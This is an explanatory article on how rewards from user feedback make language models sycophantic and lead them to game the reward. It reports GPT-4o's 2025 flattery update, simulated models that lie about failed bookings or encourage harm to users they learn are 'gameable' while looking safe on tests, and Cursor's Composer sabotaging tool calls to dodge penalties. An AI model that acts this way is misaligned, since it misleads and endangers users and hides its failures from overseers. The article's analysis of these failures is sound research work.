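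The classifier also gave low scores to proper refusals, since users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing such examples from its training data with a safety filter barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias.

The new models were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers also found that the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Changing a model's tone can itself reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the prompt included the user's belief.

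The model with the largest Love weight also learned to say goodbye too often, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. Users tend to send a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The classifier had therefore learned when people react as well as what they like. The chatty answer in the egg example gained its advantage from a similar problem, but that one came from differences between users rather than from timing.

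### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree).

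Adding a new reward can weaken an older one even if the older one's weight stays the same. In Meta's experiment, adding a Love reward with a weight of 0.3 reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

The update passed OpenAI's automated evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small share of users tried it and seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so they have the same bias as the reward they are supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

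OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavior problems could now block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

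### Manipulating simulated users

Six months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training on user feedback could produce far worse behavior than flattery. Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked with users played by a language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained Llama with KTO, using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and repeated the process with new conversations.

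| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something risky | Leave out the dangers |
| A user expresses a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had already had safety training. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

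The researchers then made only 2% of users in the first situation "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A simple calculation shows why a small share of gameable users is enough for a model to learn to treat them differently. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30%, while other users approve of them 5% and 80% of the time. If the model can't tell the users apart, encouragement gets 7% approval on average and honest advice 79%, so the best policy is to be honest with everyone. If it can, the best policy is to encourage the gameable users and be honest with the rest. Their share of the population affects how quickly the model learns this, but not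 which policy is best. The cue that identifies them can be arbitrary. In another test with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the model learned that users whose favorite color was red would reward encouragement and those who preferred blue would not.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, and when 2% of users were gameable, the model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

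The study doesn't show how common this would be in a real product. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward the harmful replies, and the booking tool always failed. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users might give such feedback, which is enough for their conclusion if the model can identify them.

### Feedback from real users in 2026

A little over a year later, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the same incentive in real feedback. They used Anthropic's Claude to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for "disempowerment potential", such as a chatbot confirming a persecution fantasy, passing judgment on someone's partner or writing a complete script for a breakup. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share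 of thumbs-up than average, consistently across topics.

The severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, even the most common severe type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. The thumbs data also can't show whether users liked the worrying part of a conversation, because each rating covers the whole exchange and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

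Developers still use such signals, though not always as a direct reward. Meta's character team uses classifiers of user reactions only to help select training examples. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' behavior and can release a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, which dates the announcement to March 2026, says the signals include whether users keep an edit and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up. In a live test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

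Flattery is less likely to get users to keep an edit than to give a response a heart, but Cursor's Composer model found other ways to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a software tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call whenever it was likely to fail at a task, since discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

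Both tricks work because users leave some outputs unlabeled. Counting those outputs as bad penalizes good answers that nobody reacted to, but ignoring them lets a model avoid bad labels by producing outputs that nobody judges.

Users' written replies contain more information than a click, but developers have had mixed success using them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) extracted feedback from two collections of real conversations. Training on what users had asked for, as well as on whether they were pleased, helped with short test questions written by people but not with longer, more complex ones.

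### Is the label's form to blame?

Much of this harm would remain if users compared two answers instead of judging one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training with a strong KL penalty makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if answers that agree with them have a higher average reward than answers that correct them. With a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can have the same effect.

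Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and β = 0.1. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry reward differs by 0.20 and the best policy agrees 76% of the time. If raters instead judge each answer on its own, and approve of agreement 70% of the time and correction 60% of the time, training on these labels raises agreement to 54%. Both formats can therefore turn a modest bias into a large one, but these results don't show which format is worse, because β has a different effect on each scale.

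*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that asking "which is better?" inevitably rewards agreement, because one verdict can't record everything a person values and agreement is easily mistaken for quality. But a thumbs-up also reduces many considerations to one verdict, so this argument gives no reason to prefer thumbs-up labels to pairwise comparisons.

Training on comparisons seems to add less sycophancy than people often assume. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language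 Models* (2026) notes that earlier evidence conflicts on whether pretrained models are already sycophantic.

One of the three models, OLMo 3, changed more during a later stage of training, even though that stage rewards answers that can be checked automatically and not users' approval. The rate at which it echoed users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. All three models learned from fixed datasets, so these results don't rule out a larger effect from live user feedback.

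Paid raters are also harder to manipulate than users, whatever form their labels take. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages contain clues about the person who will rate the answer, so the model can learn tricks that work only on some users.

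The choice between single labels and pairwise comparisons does matter for selective reaction. A user's generosity and readiness to press buttons affect single labels, but they cancel out when the same user compares two answers. Pairwise comparison would probably have weakened Meta's "bye" problem, since a user choosing between a farewell and a useful reply in mid-conversation has little reason to pick the farewell. It wouldn't have removed the reward for cheerfulness or agreement. A developer could separate the effect of selective reaction from users' preference for cheerfulness and agreement by collecting both kinds of feedback from the same users on the same answers.

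### How well the remedies work

Combining several rewards is the most common safeguard, and both Meta and OpenAI were already using it. It limits the damage when the weight on user approval is small. But in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in approval can always offset a loss elsewhere. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love reward only when an answer's helpfulness score is high, which would prevent this, but they leave it to future work.

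Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that lowers the reward for agreeing answers just enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. In the example with comparisons, the penalty would be 0.20 and the model would still agree 30% of the time. To apply it, developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. The penalty also doesn't reduce the sycophancy a model already has, which measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest is most of the total.

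Named criteria could help by replacing "Did you like this?" with a question about accuracy or clarity. In the RLBFF experiments, such criteria improved reward models, but annotators made the judgments, not users. Williams and colleagues tried something similar by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. One version of this filter followed a written list of principles. The filters often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking example, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. Asking users about accuracy wouldn't have exposed the lie, because they couldn't see the error.

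Delayed feedback addresses that problem and has the best experimental support of these remedies. Comparisons also fail when people judge too early, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* when they trained a shopping assistant on pairwise preferences from simulated customers. When the customers compared two conversations immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

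In the other version, a language model simulated what happened after each purchase, and the customers judged the conversation knowing the simulated outcome. Satisfaction and the value of purchases then rose together. A study with real participants also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction for the assistant trained this way. The method suits shopping because it is easy to check whether a product meets a customer's requirements, but a simulation of how a breakup will turn out is much less trustworthy.

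Real delayed feedback requires no simulation, but it is scarcer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting judgments repeatedly as consequences emerge. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are hard to predict from a single answer. Cursor expects the problem to ease as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result instead of one edit.

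Waiting also helps only if users discover the harm. Sharma and colleagues found a much lower share of thumbs-up than average in conversations where users had followed the chatbot's advice against their own values and often showed signs of regret. The share was higher than average in conversations where users had come to believe something false, and most of those users still believed it.
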